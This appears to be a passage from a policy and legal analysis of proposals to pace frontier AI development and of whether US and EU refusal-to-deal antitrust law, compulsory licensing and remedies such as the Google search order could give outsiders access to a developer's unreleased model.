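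In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) puts more weight on legislation than in his first essay. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also impose speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace the frontier more generally. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards these rules.

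Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm. But he objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence to set an example of doing it responsibly, an example he considers woefully inadequate. Amodei's second essay is safer than his first under antitrust law, because he can ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development without agreeing on a limit with Altman.

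### Whether pacing would narrow the gap

Suppose a company holds each model for three months before release, and the length of tasks its models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest rate. Its internal model can then handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its public one can. Pacing could change the doubling time, the holding time or both. The table shows the effect of doubling each in turn.

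| What pacing changes | Doubling time | Holding time | Task length, internal model relative to public one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 months | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Development slows | 7.2 months | 3 months | 1.3 times |
| Releases come later | 3.6 months | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| Both | 7.2 months | 6 months | 1.8 times |

The gap narrows if pacing slows development itself but widens if it only delays releases, though customers see the same apparent slowdown at first in both cases. Amodei's plan could do both, because he wants capabilities to improve more slowly and companies to take more time to make each model safe. In the last row, those effects cancel out, so the public remains as far behind as before while the models available to it improve half as fast.

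Which row is closest to the truth would depend on whether compliance can be verified. Anyone can see when a company launches a product, but only people with inside access can tell whether it has slowed its training or its internal use of AI. A company could therefore appear to comply by delaying launches without slowing either. Amodei's evaluators are meant to prevent this by examining training as well as finished models. Without them, a pacing agreement would be more likely to hide the gap than to narrow it.

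Followers outside the agreement could also catch up while the leaders slowed down, which would weaken the leaders' hold on the best models. Amodei wants to prevent Chinese developers from catching up this way. He presents pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead, and he wants to keep the controls on chip exports. If his plan worked, regulators would have more time to respond, but Moonshot would be no closer to matching Anthropic's models.

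## Suing for access to an unreleased model: refusal-to-deal law in the United States and Europe

Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply to a company that withholds a model on its own, so an outsider who wants access must rely on the rules for a single powerful firm. These are Section 2 of the Act in the United States and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Both usually allow a refusal to deal, which is a firm's decision not to supply a rival or customer, but courts have made a few exceptions. Several of these concern an essential facility, an input that a dominant firm controls and that rivals need but cannot practically duplicate.

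Suppose a developer has a model that finds and repairs software flaws far better than any model on sale. Only the developer's staff can query the model, which they use to write and test a security product that the developer sells. Two outsiders sue for access. One is a rival that makes security software and offers to pay the same price as for the developer's best public model. The other is a bank that already buys the developer's public models and wants the stronger one to check its own systems. Neither is likely to sue if the developer keeps the model's existence secret.

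### Monopoly power

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to monopolise a market or try to. The leading modern decision on refusals to deal is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) (*Trinko*). The Court explained that a plaintiff must prove that the firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. Charging a monopoly price is legal in itself, because the chance to do so encourages firms to take the risks that lead to new products.

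Monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competition. Judges usually infer it from a large market share that newcomers cannot easily erode. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough, 60 or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly too little. Lawyers still use those figures as a rough guide.

A withheld model has no sales and so no market share, which means the rival must point to a market in which the developer sells something. The developer may have a small share of the security software market until the model has improved its product. In the market for frontier models, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best products roughly tied on benchmarks in November 2026. Benchmarks don't measure market share, but the tie makes it hard to argue that either company could raise prices without losing customers to the other.

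The rival could instead allege attempted monopolisation, which requires only a dangerous probability that the developer will gain a monopoly. A model far ahead of everyone else's might create that probability. But the rival would still have to show anticompetitive conduct, and the refusal is the only conduct it can complain of.

### From railway bridges to telephone lines

The idea of an essential facility goes back to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railway companies had bought up the bridges, ferries and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis, and the Supreme Court ordered the group to admit other railways on reasonable terms. The Court later explained that joint action is more dangerous to competition than a single company's conduct. It is also easier to put right, because a judge can simply order the group to admit the outsider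 on the members' terms. The case therefore gives very little help to a rival seeking access to a model that one developer trained alone, since there is no group for the rival to join.

*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) concerned a single firm. Otter Tail sold electricity in many small towns. When its contracts expired, some of the towns wanted to set up their own electricity companies, which needed Otter Tail to sell them power or carry other producers' power over its lines. Otter Tail refused, and the Supreme Court found that it had broken Section 2. In *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2022), Hovenkamp reads the case as filling a gap in utility regulation, where a duty to share was already normal policy.

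In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court turned these ideas into a test with four elements that a plaintiff must prove. MCI sold long-distance calls but could reach its customers' telephones only through AT&T's local networks, and AT&T had refused some of the connections MCI needed. The table applies the four elements to the security model.

| Element | The rival's argument | The developer's answer |
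|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | Nobody else has this model | It has no monopoly in any market where it sells |
| A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it | Training an equal would cost billions | Other companies have matched such models within months |
| The monopolist denied the competitor its use | The developer rejected a paid offer | None |
| Sharing is feasible | The developer already runs an interface for other models | Its chips are busy and the rival might copy the model |

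The second element, that the rival cannot duplicate the facility, is the hardest for the rival to prove. MCI could not run a second wire to every American home, but anyone with enough chips and researchers can try to train a better model. Moonshot matched Claude Mythos Preview on simulated attacks within about seven months. A small security company could not do the same, but Moonshot's success would make it hard to argue that the model is impossible to duplicate.

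The fourth element depends on spare capacity. Hovenkamp's example is a factory that already runs around the clock. Forcing its owner to share it would only move production from one firm to another, so a duty to deal would do no good. A developer whose chips are all in use can make the same argument.

The bank's claim fails at an earlier step because American law protects competition between rivals. The party refused must be an actual or potential competitor, and the bank is only a would-be customer. The bank also buys the rival's software, so it could try complaining that this software is worse because the rival lacks access. The plaintiff in *Trinko* was likewise a customer of the competitor, and three of the nine justices would have dismissed its suit solely because the competitor was better placed to sue.

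### Ski tickets and products that nobody has sold

In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), a refusal-to-deal claim succeeded. One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket for all four. The larger company repeatedly demanded more of the proceeds and then cancelled the ticket. The smaller company tried to recreate it by offering, in effect, to buy the larger company's lift tickets at full retail price, but the larger company refused even that. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because the jury could reasonably conclude that it had given up immediate profit to weaken a competitor.

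In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. A 1996 law required Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York State, to rent parts of its network to competitors. In late 1999, competitors complained that Verizon was not filling many of their orders, and Verizon eventually paid $3 million to the Treasury and owed the competitors $10 million. A New York law firm that bought its telephone service from one of those competitors, AT&T, then sued Verizon under Section 2.

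The Court rejected the claim. The ski company had ended an arrangement that it had chosen and presumably profited from, which suggested a bad motive. Verizon had shared its network only because the law required it, so neither its poor service nor its reluctance to sell at a regulated price based on cost showed why it might refuse.

The justices thought a more fundamental difference was whether the company already sold what its rival wanted. The ski company had refused its rival a product that it sold to the public, and Otter Tail already carried power for some customers. But the parts of the network that Verizon had to share existed "only deep within the bowels of Verizon", and Verizon had to design new systems before anyone else could use them.

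A model on a company's internal servers fits that description well. It has no price and no paying users, and the developer may have to add safeguards before giving outsiders access. The rival can reply that connecting one more model to an existing interface takes far less work than opening up a telephone network. That is a good answer to the objection about expense, but the developer still isn't selling the model to anyone. The rival's offer is also unlike the one in *Aspen Skiing*, because the rival is offering to pay the price of a different, weaker model.

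The American claim therefore fails even if the rival can prove monopoly power. According to Hovenkamp, federal appeals courts increasingly require proof that the defendant sacrificed short-term profit, typically by ending voluntary dealings with the rival. Here the developer and the rival had no dealings to end. Relying on the essential-facilities doctrine in *MCI* would not save the claim, because the Supreme Court has never recognised that doctrine and in *Trinko* declined either to adopt or to reject it.

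### Three reasons for caution

The Court's first reason for rarely ordering a firm to share was that forced sharing discourages investment. A firm has less reason to build an advantage it must share, and its rivals have less reason to build their own. This reasoning applies with some force to frontier models, which are very expensive to train. It is also consistent with what followers have done, since several trained strong models when they could not query the leader's best one.

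Its second reason was that judges would become central planners, setting the price, the quantity and every other term. To order access to a model, a judge would have to decide the price of a million tokens and how many tokens the rival could buy per day. The judge would also have to decide whether the rival may train on the model's outputs, which safeguards apply and whether the order covers the next version. A developer that dislikes the order could provide access but slow the responses or filter them excessively, which would soon bring the parties back to court.

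Finally, the Court feared that forcing competitors to negotiate would help them collude. Two AI companies bargaining over an unreleased model would learn about each other's capabilities, costs and launch plans. They would need much the same information for the kind of slowdown alleged in *Buist v. Anthropic*.

The Court thought antitrust had little to add because federal and state regulators were already enforcing Verizon's duty to share. AI developers have no comparable duty to supply their rivals, which leaves more for antitrust to do, so this part of the opinion favours the rival. But the lack of such a duty also means no expert agency could supervise an order, and the Court endorsed the view that judges should not impose a duty they cannot adequately supervise.

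### Why the usual proof misses exclusion

Hovenkamp explains a serious flaw in requiring proof of a profit sacrifice. Two firms make a deal only if it raises their combined profits, because otherwise no price leaves both better off. Competition usually lowers combined profits, so a monopolist will almost always refuse a deal that creates real competition in its own market, and it sacrifices no short-term profit by refusing.

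Suppose the developer has become the only seller of top-grade security software and earns $900 million a year. In a standard textbook model of two identical sellers, if the rival got the developer's AI model and sold an equal product, each would earn $400 million before any access fee. Even if the rival paid its entire $400 million for access, the developer would earn only $800 million, so it would be at least $100 million a year better off refusing.

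Courts have two main ways to judge such a refusal:

- Under the profit-sacrifice test, they ask whether the developer gave up profit in the short term. It did not, since it kept $900 million instead of $800 million or less.
- Under the no-economic-sense test, they ask whether the refusal would pay if it did not keep the rival out. It would not. If the developer's own sales were safe, any fee above the cost of running the model would be extra profit.

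The same refusal passes one test and fails the other, and most appeals courts prefer the test it passes. The rival therefore loses, even though the developer refused purely to keep the rival out. The ski company was unusual because it turned down money it could have had at once. A developer with a large lead has more to protect, so it is less likely to make a sacrifice that a plaintiff could prove.

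The second test might not help the rival, because a developer can usually give another reason for refusing. It may need the chips for its own research, or fear that the rival will distil the model. In either case, the refusal makes sense even if the rival could never take a customer from the developer.

### Television listings, newspapers and server software

Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. A firm is dominant if it can act largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on 3 September, describe how the Commission treats dominant firms that exclude competitors. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) notes that the Commission considers dominance unlikely below a 40% market share,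 unless, for example, customers generally depend on the firm. The test for dominance is easier to meet than the American standard, though the developer in the example might still not meet it.

Four cases before 2010 established when a dominant firm can be ordered to share. In *Magill* (1995), television broadcasters in Ireland and Britain each published a weekly guide to their own programmes. They used copyright to stop a small publisher, Magill, from producing one guide to all the channels. The Court of Justice ruled that this was an abuse, because viewers wanted a combined guide, no broadcaster offered one and nobody else had the listings.

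*Bronner* (1998) set a much stricter limit. The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use the only national home-delivery service for daily papers, which belonged to a much larger competitor. The Court said the publisher would have to show that the service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Post, shops and kiosks counted as substitutes even if they were less convenient. The publisher would also have to show that a second delivery service would not be viable even for a newspaper with a circulation as large as its competitor's, not just that a small newspaper couldn't afford one.

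In *IMS Health* (2004), a company that sold data on German drug sales refused to license its copyrighted map, which divided the country into 1,860 small areas. Drug companies had helped design the map and had built their own systems around it. The Court held that such a refusal could be an abuse if the company seeking the license intended to offer something new that customers wanted. This could apply even if the owner had never sold the input separately, as long as there was a potential or even hypothetical market for it.

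*Microsoft* (2007) loosened the conditions. Microsoft had refused to give competing makers of server software the technical information their products needed to work properly with Windows. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld the Commission's finding of abuse. It accepted that the refusal could eliminate effective competition even if a few competitors survived in niches. It also accepted harm to technical development in general as sufficient, without requiring proof that the refusal had blocked a particular new product. Zapata Sevilla, a competition-law scholar, is among those who think this lowered the standard considerably.

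The rival's European claim does not fail for the same reason as its American claim, because under *IMS Health* a European court can order access to an input that its owner has never sold. The court can do so even if the developer would have to prepare the model for outsiders, since the European Commission notes that in *Microsoft* the company first had to write the information down in a usable form.

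*Bronner* is the next obstacle to the claim. The rival already sells security software without the model, which suggests that it can stay in business without access. Under the guidelines, a substitute normally defeats the claim even if it is less advantageous, so an open-weight model or another company's product may be enough. The rival also can't argue that it is too small to train an equal model if a company of the developer's size could train one. If the model counts as intellectual property, the rival must usually plan to offer something that the developer does not, and a second security product with the same functions would not qualify.

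The rival's best argument is that an equal model will arrive too late if customers sign long contracts during the seven months it takes to match the developer's model. The European Commission says that the time needed to duplicate an input is relevant. But the argument would stretch *Bronner*, because the Court there did not deal with an advantage that disappears by itself within a year and that the developer's next model may then renew.

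The bank again has a weak claim, because these cases protect firms that compete in a market further down the chain. It might point out that Article 102 forbids a dominant firm to limit production or technical development in ways that harm consumers. But it would in effect be asking a court to order a product launch, which none of the four cases supports.

### Android Auto and models built for others

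The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) concerned Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass in Italy, an app for finding and reserving electric-car charging points. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto. Google refused, citing security and the effort of creating a new template, and the Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

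JuicePass worked without Android Auto, so Enel would have lost under *Bronner*, but the Court decided that *Bronner* did not apply. When a dominant firm develops a platform intending to let other companies use it, refusing one of them access can be an abuse even if the platform only makes the app more attractive. The owner planned for outside users from the start, so an order to admit one more does little to discourage investment. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) also contrasts *Bronner*'s delivery network with a platform created for third parties.

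*Bronner* still governs a model that a developer built solely for its own use, but "solely" is open to argument. In *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, a talk given in a personal capacity, Castillo de la Torre (2025), a director in the Commission's legal service, focuses on the developer's purpose when it decided to build the platform. Many withheld models probably began as products. If the rival found internal plans to sell the security model, it could argue that the developer built it for others and later changed its mind. The guidelines support this argument because they list developing an input for third parties and then providing no access at all as a possible abuse.

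The argument is untested for AI, and the facts may be unclear because a developer often trains one large base model and adapts it both for sale and for internal work. A court would have to decide whether the relevant input is the base model, which has outside users in some form, or the internal version, which has none. A developer could also protect itself by recording from the start that a model is for internal use. The rule might then encourage companies to plan fewer releases.

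A model is harder to defend as purely internal once some outsiders can use it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners, so a European security company that was left out could argue that the model was always meant for outside use. The company would still have to prove dominance and harm to competition, and Anthropic would have a strong defence. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that Google could refuse access if opening its platform would endanger the platform's security. White & Case add that under the guidelines a dominant firm may also rely on a genuine public interest. Keeping a hacking tool away from attackers is an obvious candidate, but that argument is less convincing against a reputable company that accepts the same conditions as the partners.

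### What the guidelines and the Digital Markets Act change

The European Commission's new guidelines, which have applied since 10 October 2026, keep the *Bronner* test for inputs that a firm developed solely for its own use, which would include a model that its owner keeps to itself. The Commission explains that an order to share would interfere with property, freedom of contract and the incentive to invest. The guidelines do not bind the EU courts, but they make the Commission unlikely to bring the rival's case under a less demanding test.

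A statute requiring developers to open their models to rivals would make a European antitrust claim easier and an American one harder. In Europe, *Bronner* does not protect a dominant firm that another law already obliges to share. In the United States, under *Trinko*, an existing duty to share leaves antitrust law with little or nothing to add.

The Digital Markets Act is the EU's separate law for the largest online platforms. The Commission designates companies as "gatekeepers" for services listed in the Act, such as search engines and app stores. Gatekeepers must then follow fixed rules, even if no one has proved abuse. Zapata Sevilla wrote in 2024, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, that general-purpose AI models were not among the listed services.

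Adding them to the list would probably not help the rival. The act covers services through which businesses reach consumers, and normally presumes that a service is important enough if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. A popular chatbot could reach those figures, but a model that only its developer's staff can query has no outside users.

### Whether courts should be more willing to order access

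Zapata Sevilla argues for a strict standard. He expects the market for the most capable models to become concentrated, and acknowledges that their owners might shut competitors out of markets that depend on them. But he thinks that ordering access too readily would sacrifice long-term innovation for short-term competition, because companies would invest less in models they had to share. He prefers voluntary licensing while the market is young. For cases that do reach court, he suggests relaxing the indispensability requirement and focusing on whether the owner had a good reason to refuse.

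Six months after his article appeared, the Court of Justice decided *Android Auto* and ruled contrary to his position on platforms built for others to use. His argument about investment is also weaker for a withheld model than for one on the market. Customers share in the benefit of a company's spending when it sells its best model, but if it withholds the model, they benefit only as far as its other products improve. This weakens one of the main justifications for protecting the developer, though it doesn't make the model indispensable to anybody.

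Hovenkamp proposes dividing refusals to deal into two kinds, which he illustrates with a company that has a monopoly on satellite internet in rural areas. A primary refusal, in his terms, is the company refusing to let competitors sell internet access over its satellites, because an order to share would destroy the monopoly it earned by building them. If the company instead blocks other companies' internet telephone services to protect its own, he calls this a secondary refusal. Those companies developed their own product and need only a connection to customers, and the satellite monopoly would survive an order to let them in.

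He would make secondary refusals much easier to challenge by judging them on how much of the telephone market the company had closed off. He would leave primary refusals alone unless patent law, regulation or another source outside antitrust law denied the owner the right to exclude competitors. He wants this reform because almost all complaints against dominant platforms concern secondary refusals, and courts applying current law dismiss the good complaints along with the bad.

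The refusal in the example is closer to a primary refusal, so the rival would lose under the reform too. The rival might look like the telephone companies because it has its own security software, but the core technology would come from the developer. The rival wants the developer's model to find and repair flaws, which is what customers would pay for. It would have a better case if it had built an equally good scanner and only needed it to work with a coding assistant that the developer sells, but that dispute would be about a product already on the market.

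Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, doubts that antitrust authorities should intervene in AI at this stage. He points out that leaders in digital markets have often fallen quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone. He also finds that partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers mostly help newcomers by giving them money and computing power. The close race between Anthropic and OpenAI supports his view of the market for products. But his evidence concerns partnerships and products that competitors can see, and a fall that takes several years may come too late to limit what a company does with a model.

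Zapata Sevilla, Hovenkamp and Barnett offer little hope to someone suing for access to a model that its developer has never shared. Barnett would wait for evidence of harm. Zapata Sevilla and Hovenkamp both want to protect the investment behind the model, and their reforms differ from current law mainly on access to systems that outsiders already use or were meant to use.

### Access that a developer sold and then withdrew

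The rival would have a stronger case if the developer had previously sold it access to the security model. Suppose the developer sells the rival access for a year, then launches its own security product and closes the rival's account, while other customers continue to buy the same model at the list price. The rival offers to pay that price, and the developer refuses.

In the United States, this closely resembles *Aspen Skiing*. The developer has ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, sells the product to others, and has refused to sell it to the rival even at the retail price. The rival would still have to prove monopoly power and overcome the developer's reasons for refusing. Fear of distillation would be a plausible reason if the rival had sent millions of systematic queries.

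Even then, withdrawing access may not be enough to make the developer liable. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Novell, the owner of the word processor WordPerfect, complained that Microsoft had withdrawn access to parts of Windows 95 that it had earlier shared with software companies. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, ruled for Microsoft because Novell had not shown that Microsoft sacrificed short-term profit. Hovenkamp points out that Gorsuch conceded in the same opinion that a firm can exclude rivals without such a sacrifice. The developer could also argue that it sacrificed no short-term profit if its new security product earned more than the developer lost in access fees.

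A developer could also keep the account open but make the service worse, for example by slowing its answers or supplying a weaker version of the model. American plaintiffs have difficulty challenging this because the Supreme Court held in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) that a telephone company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals also had no duty to offer them favourable wholesale terms. Shulman, an antitrust lawyer, says in *Refusals to Deal* that *Trinko* and *linkLine* together have cast serious doubt on the old limits on monopolists.

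European law is much more generous to the rival. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), a company that made the raw material for a tuberculosis drug stopped supplying an Italian drug maker after deciding to make the drug itself, and the Court of Justice held that this was an abuse. The European Commission now says that a supplier may commit an abuse by cutting off an existing customer that competes with it further down the supply chain and places normal orders, even if the input is not indispensable. Unfair terms that degrade or delay access can also be an abuse. Castillo de la Torre observes that the authorities have long been suspicious of such changes in conduct, since a firm that used to sell an input to others can hardly claim that its business depended on keeping it to itself.

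Anthropic came close to this situation when it secretly diverted suspected distillation queries from Claude Fable 5 to an older model. If a dominant developer did this to a competitor's ordinary queries, the competitor would have a serious complaint under the guidelines. The developer would have to show that it was protecting itself against copying and that a milder measure, such as a cap on queries, would not have worked.

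Even a successful claim would cover only what the developer used to sell. By the time of a judgment, the developer may have a stronger model that it has never offered to anyone, and the American claim to that model fails for that reason. In Europe, the rival could argue that it had bought access to the developer's best model at any given time, but a developer can avoid this by naming each version in its contracts. The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason not to start selling, because offering a model to competitors creates a legal risk and keeping it in-house from the start creates almost none.

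### Uses outside any market

US and European antitrust law both protect competition in the sale of goods and services. If the developer uses its model to hack into a rival's network, plan a political campaign or win an argument with a regulator, it may break other laws, but a refusal-to-deal claim would have no market in which to show harm to competition. Hovenkamp makes the more general point that antitrust liability covers conduct that deprives the public of the economic benefits of competition, and that some conduct is harmful for other reasons.

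Internal research is less clear-cut, since the developer will probably sell what the research produces. The rival could describe the withheld model as an input for making the next generation of models. It would have to show that nobody can compete in frontier models without that input. But the companies best able to bring such a claim already compete with frontier models of their own, which disproves it. A university that wants the model for basic science has no claim, because it does not compete with the developer in any market.

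When the state is the user, the plaintiff cannot use competition law against the user either. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a maker of mail sacks accused the Postal Service of suppressing competition. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws did not apply to the Postal Service because it was part of the federal government. In Europe, suppliers of medical goods complained that Spain's public health bodies abused their buying power by paying late. The Court of Justice ruled in *FENIN* (2006) that a body buying goods for a non-economic purpose is not acting as a business, so competition law does not cover the purchase. Defence, policing and intelligence fall outside competition law for similar reasons.

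The developer that supplies the state is still a private company, so a competing contractor could sue it. But the contractor would face the same obstacles as the rival in the example. It also may not know that the model exists, the evidence may be classified, and the developer can say that its government told it to supply nobody else. If a ministry trained the model itself, there would be no company to sue.

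## Licences ordered by law: AT&amp;T's patents, Google's search data and march-in rights

A plaintiff who won a refusal-to-deal case would still need an order that gave it something useful before the developer's lead ended. The traditional order is a compulsory licence, which lets others use protected technology without the owner's consent. A US court required AT&T to license its patents this way in 1956, and another ordered Google to share search data in 2025. Federal agencies can also "march in" and license taxpayer-funded inventions, though they have hardly tried.

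### How AT&T's patents became free

In the 1940s AT&T controlled most American telephone service through its local operating companies. They bought their equipment from Western Electric, which used inventions from Bell Laboratories. AT&T and these subsidiaries were together known as the Bell System. On 14 January 1949 the US government sued AT&T and Western Electric under the Sherman Act, accusing them of shutting competitors out of the equipment market through exclusive contracts and refusals to license patents. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms.

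*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department helped prevent the break-up. Bell had worked on radar in the Second World War and later ran a nuclear weapons laboratory. With the department's support, AT&T got the suit frozen in 1952 on the grounds that the Korean War effort needed Bell. The Secretary of Defense later told the Attorney General that losing Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In 1954 AT&T proposed settling the suit by licensing its patents.

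The two sides settled on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties have agreed. Judge Biunno (1981), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, noted that the court had taken no testimony and decided no issue of fact or law. The decree confined Bell to telecommunications but did not break it up. Bell had to license its existing patents free of charge to any applicant except three large companies that already had licensing agreements with it. It had to license its later patents for a reasonable fee. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents.

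### What the free patents changed

New patents cite the older ones they build on, so Watzinger and colleagues used citations by other companies to measure how much innovation followed from Bell's patents. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners. Each match came from the same year and technology class and had received the same number of citations before 1949. They then compared both groups between 1949–1954 and 1955–1960:

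effect = (Bell after − Bell before) − (others after − others before)

Citations fell in both groups as the patents aged. The average Bell patent went from 0.179 citations a year to 0.135, a drop of 0.044, while the average matched patent went from 0.183 to 0.119, a drop of 0.064. The difference of 0.020 citations per patent per year is the decree's effect, a 17% increase over the 0.115 or so that a Bell patent would have received without it. The increase began in 1955, after Bell had proposed the licensing but before the decree took effect.

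Young, small firms and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32%, and everyone else by 6%. Companies that already had access to the patents, such as General Electric, showed no increase, so the rise is unlikely to have come from Bell's fields becoming more popular.

Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the suit was about. Competitors could now use Bell's telephone patents, but the main buyers of telephone equipment were Bell's own operating companies, which kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. In other industries, companies could use Bell's patents and sell to customers Bell did not control. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that licensing alone does little against a company that controls the rest of the market. The government sued again in 1974, and that case ended in Bell's break-up.

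For AI, this suggests that a licence would help a drug company or a materials laboratory more than a rival AI developer, which could use the leader's methods but would still need enough chips to train and run a competing model. The comparison is loose, because Bell kept out competitors by controlling buyers, while a rival AI developer can buy chips from someone other than the leader.

Compelled access is also worth less when the technology dates quickly. Bell had filed the affected patents around 1943 on average, so the decree opened technology that was about twelve years old. A circuit of that age could still be worth copying in 1956, but followers overtake a frontier model within months.

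Bell's overall patenting after 1955 stayed close to what Watzinger and colleagues would have expected, despite owners' fear that forced sharing will make research pointless. Bell did build somewhat less on its own patents, but that loss was smaller than the gain elsewhere. Bell was unusual, however, because regulators set its prices to give it a steady return and the decree barred it from the other industries where its patents were useful. An AI developer has no guaranteed return and faces no such ban, so it might reduce its investment more.

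Bell also appears to have delayed its pending patents because of the cut-off date. Patents issued after the decree could earn royalties, and from early 1955 Bell's pending patents took longer to issue than comparable ones. An order that covered every model released before a certain date would give developers a similar reason to delay releases.

### The transistor and the nine-day course

Bell Labs invented the transistor, the basic component of modern electronics, in 1947. With the antitrust suit pending, Bell's managers did not want to look like monopolists, so they offered licences on standard terms well before the decree. In April 1952 more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day transistor symposium, which included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory. Thirty companies then took licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties.

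Watzinger and colleagues estimate that citations to 204 patents by the transistor's inventors and their collaborators rose by 52% after licensing began. They warn against taking the size of this increase literally, because such an exceptional invention might have attracted more work anyway. Citations did not rise much further in 1956, when the licences became free. Companies had apparently gained more from being allowed to use the transistor and learning how to make it than they did from the lower price.

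If a court applied the terms of the 1956 decree to a withheld model, other companies could use the developer's patented methods without fear of a lawsuit, but they would not get the weights or any training methods the developer had kept secret. Bell's symposium was closer to what a competitor needs to catch up. Bell held it four years before the decree, so a lawsuit can lead a company to share what it knows long before a judge rules. But Bell's managers were trying to save their company from a break-up, and a developer that expects to win in court has less reason to teach its competitors.

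### What Google has to share

The US government and a group of states sued Google on 20 October 2020, and more states followed in December. On 5 August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general internet search and in the text advertisements that appear with the results. The court held a second trial, on remedies, gave its opinion on 2 September 2025 and issued its *Final Judgment* (2025) on 5 December. The order took effect 60 days later and lasts six years.

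Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to supply four things:

- **Facts about the search index.** For each page, competitors get an identifier, the web address and a note of duplicates. They also learn when Google first saw and last visited the page, its spam score and the type of device it is for.
- **Data from American users.** This is the data Google uses to build and run GLUE and RankEmbed, two models that help to rank search results. Google must hand it over at least twice during the six years.
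- **Live search results.** A competitor can get a five-year licence to show Google's results to its own users. In the first year it may do so for at most 40% of its US queries. The share then falls, so that competitors have to build their own search engines.
- **Text advertisements**, also under a five-year licence.

Google must provide the index facts and user data at marginal cost, the direct cost of supplying one more unit. It must offer search results and advertisements on terms at least as good as those its other customers get.

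The recipients are "qualified competitors", which can include companies that make AI chatbots as well as those that make search engines. A company qualifies if it meets data-security standards, accepts regular audits, poses no risk to national security and shows that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. It must requalify every year. It may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertisements or a chatbot, and may not pass it on without permission.

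Before Google shares any user data, the government and states must decide how to protect people's privacy, and Google then has up to six months to build the safeguards. A technical committee of five independent experts, paid by Google, advises the government and states. The committee can interview Google's staff, inspect its systems and study its source code, but it cannot discuss its work in public.

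The user-data part of the order lets Google withhold its intellectual property and trade secrets, including ranking signals and "post-trained LLMs" (large language models). An order about search thus explicitly protects the kind of asset that a follower would most want. Mehta also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system, or to require screens where users choose a search engine. He rejected a complete ban on Google paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that he feared a ban would hurt small browser makers and raise phone prices.

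Google is appealing against the liability finding, arguing that it won by competing on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants the appeals court to uphold that finding and reverse Mehta's decision to let the payments continue (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They also disagree about what the existing order requires, and Google complains that the enforcers' latest measures go beyond anything Mehta intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

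In July 2026 the EU ordered similar sharing under the Digital Markets Act, requiring Google to give anonymised search data to rival search engines and to chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Google must provide daily records for five years at prices based on cost. It had argued for removing more than 90% of unique queries from the data, but lost (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). On 29 September Google asked an EU court to suspend the order, citing privacy risks (The News International, 2026, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*).

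Orders like these would extract very little from a developer that withholds a model. The equivalent of Google's user data would be a record of the developer's own staff's prompts and the model's outputs. That could help a follower to distil the model, but it would also reveal the developer's research. The licence for live results is a better precedent because it resembles access through an interface. But Mehta could base the licence's terms on Google's existing contracts with other customers, and a court would have no such contracts to use for a withheld model because it has no customers.

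### Years in court, months of lead

Kimi K3.1 Pro took about seven months to match Claude Mythos Preview on simulated attacks. The table uses that lead as a unit of time.
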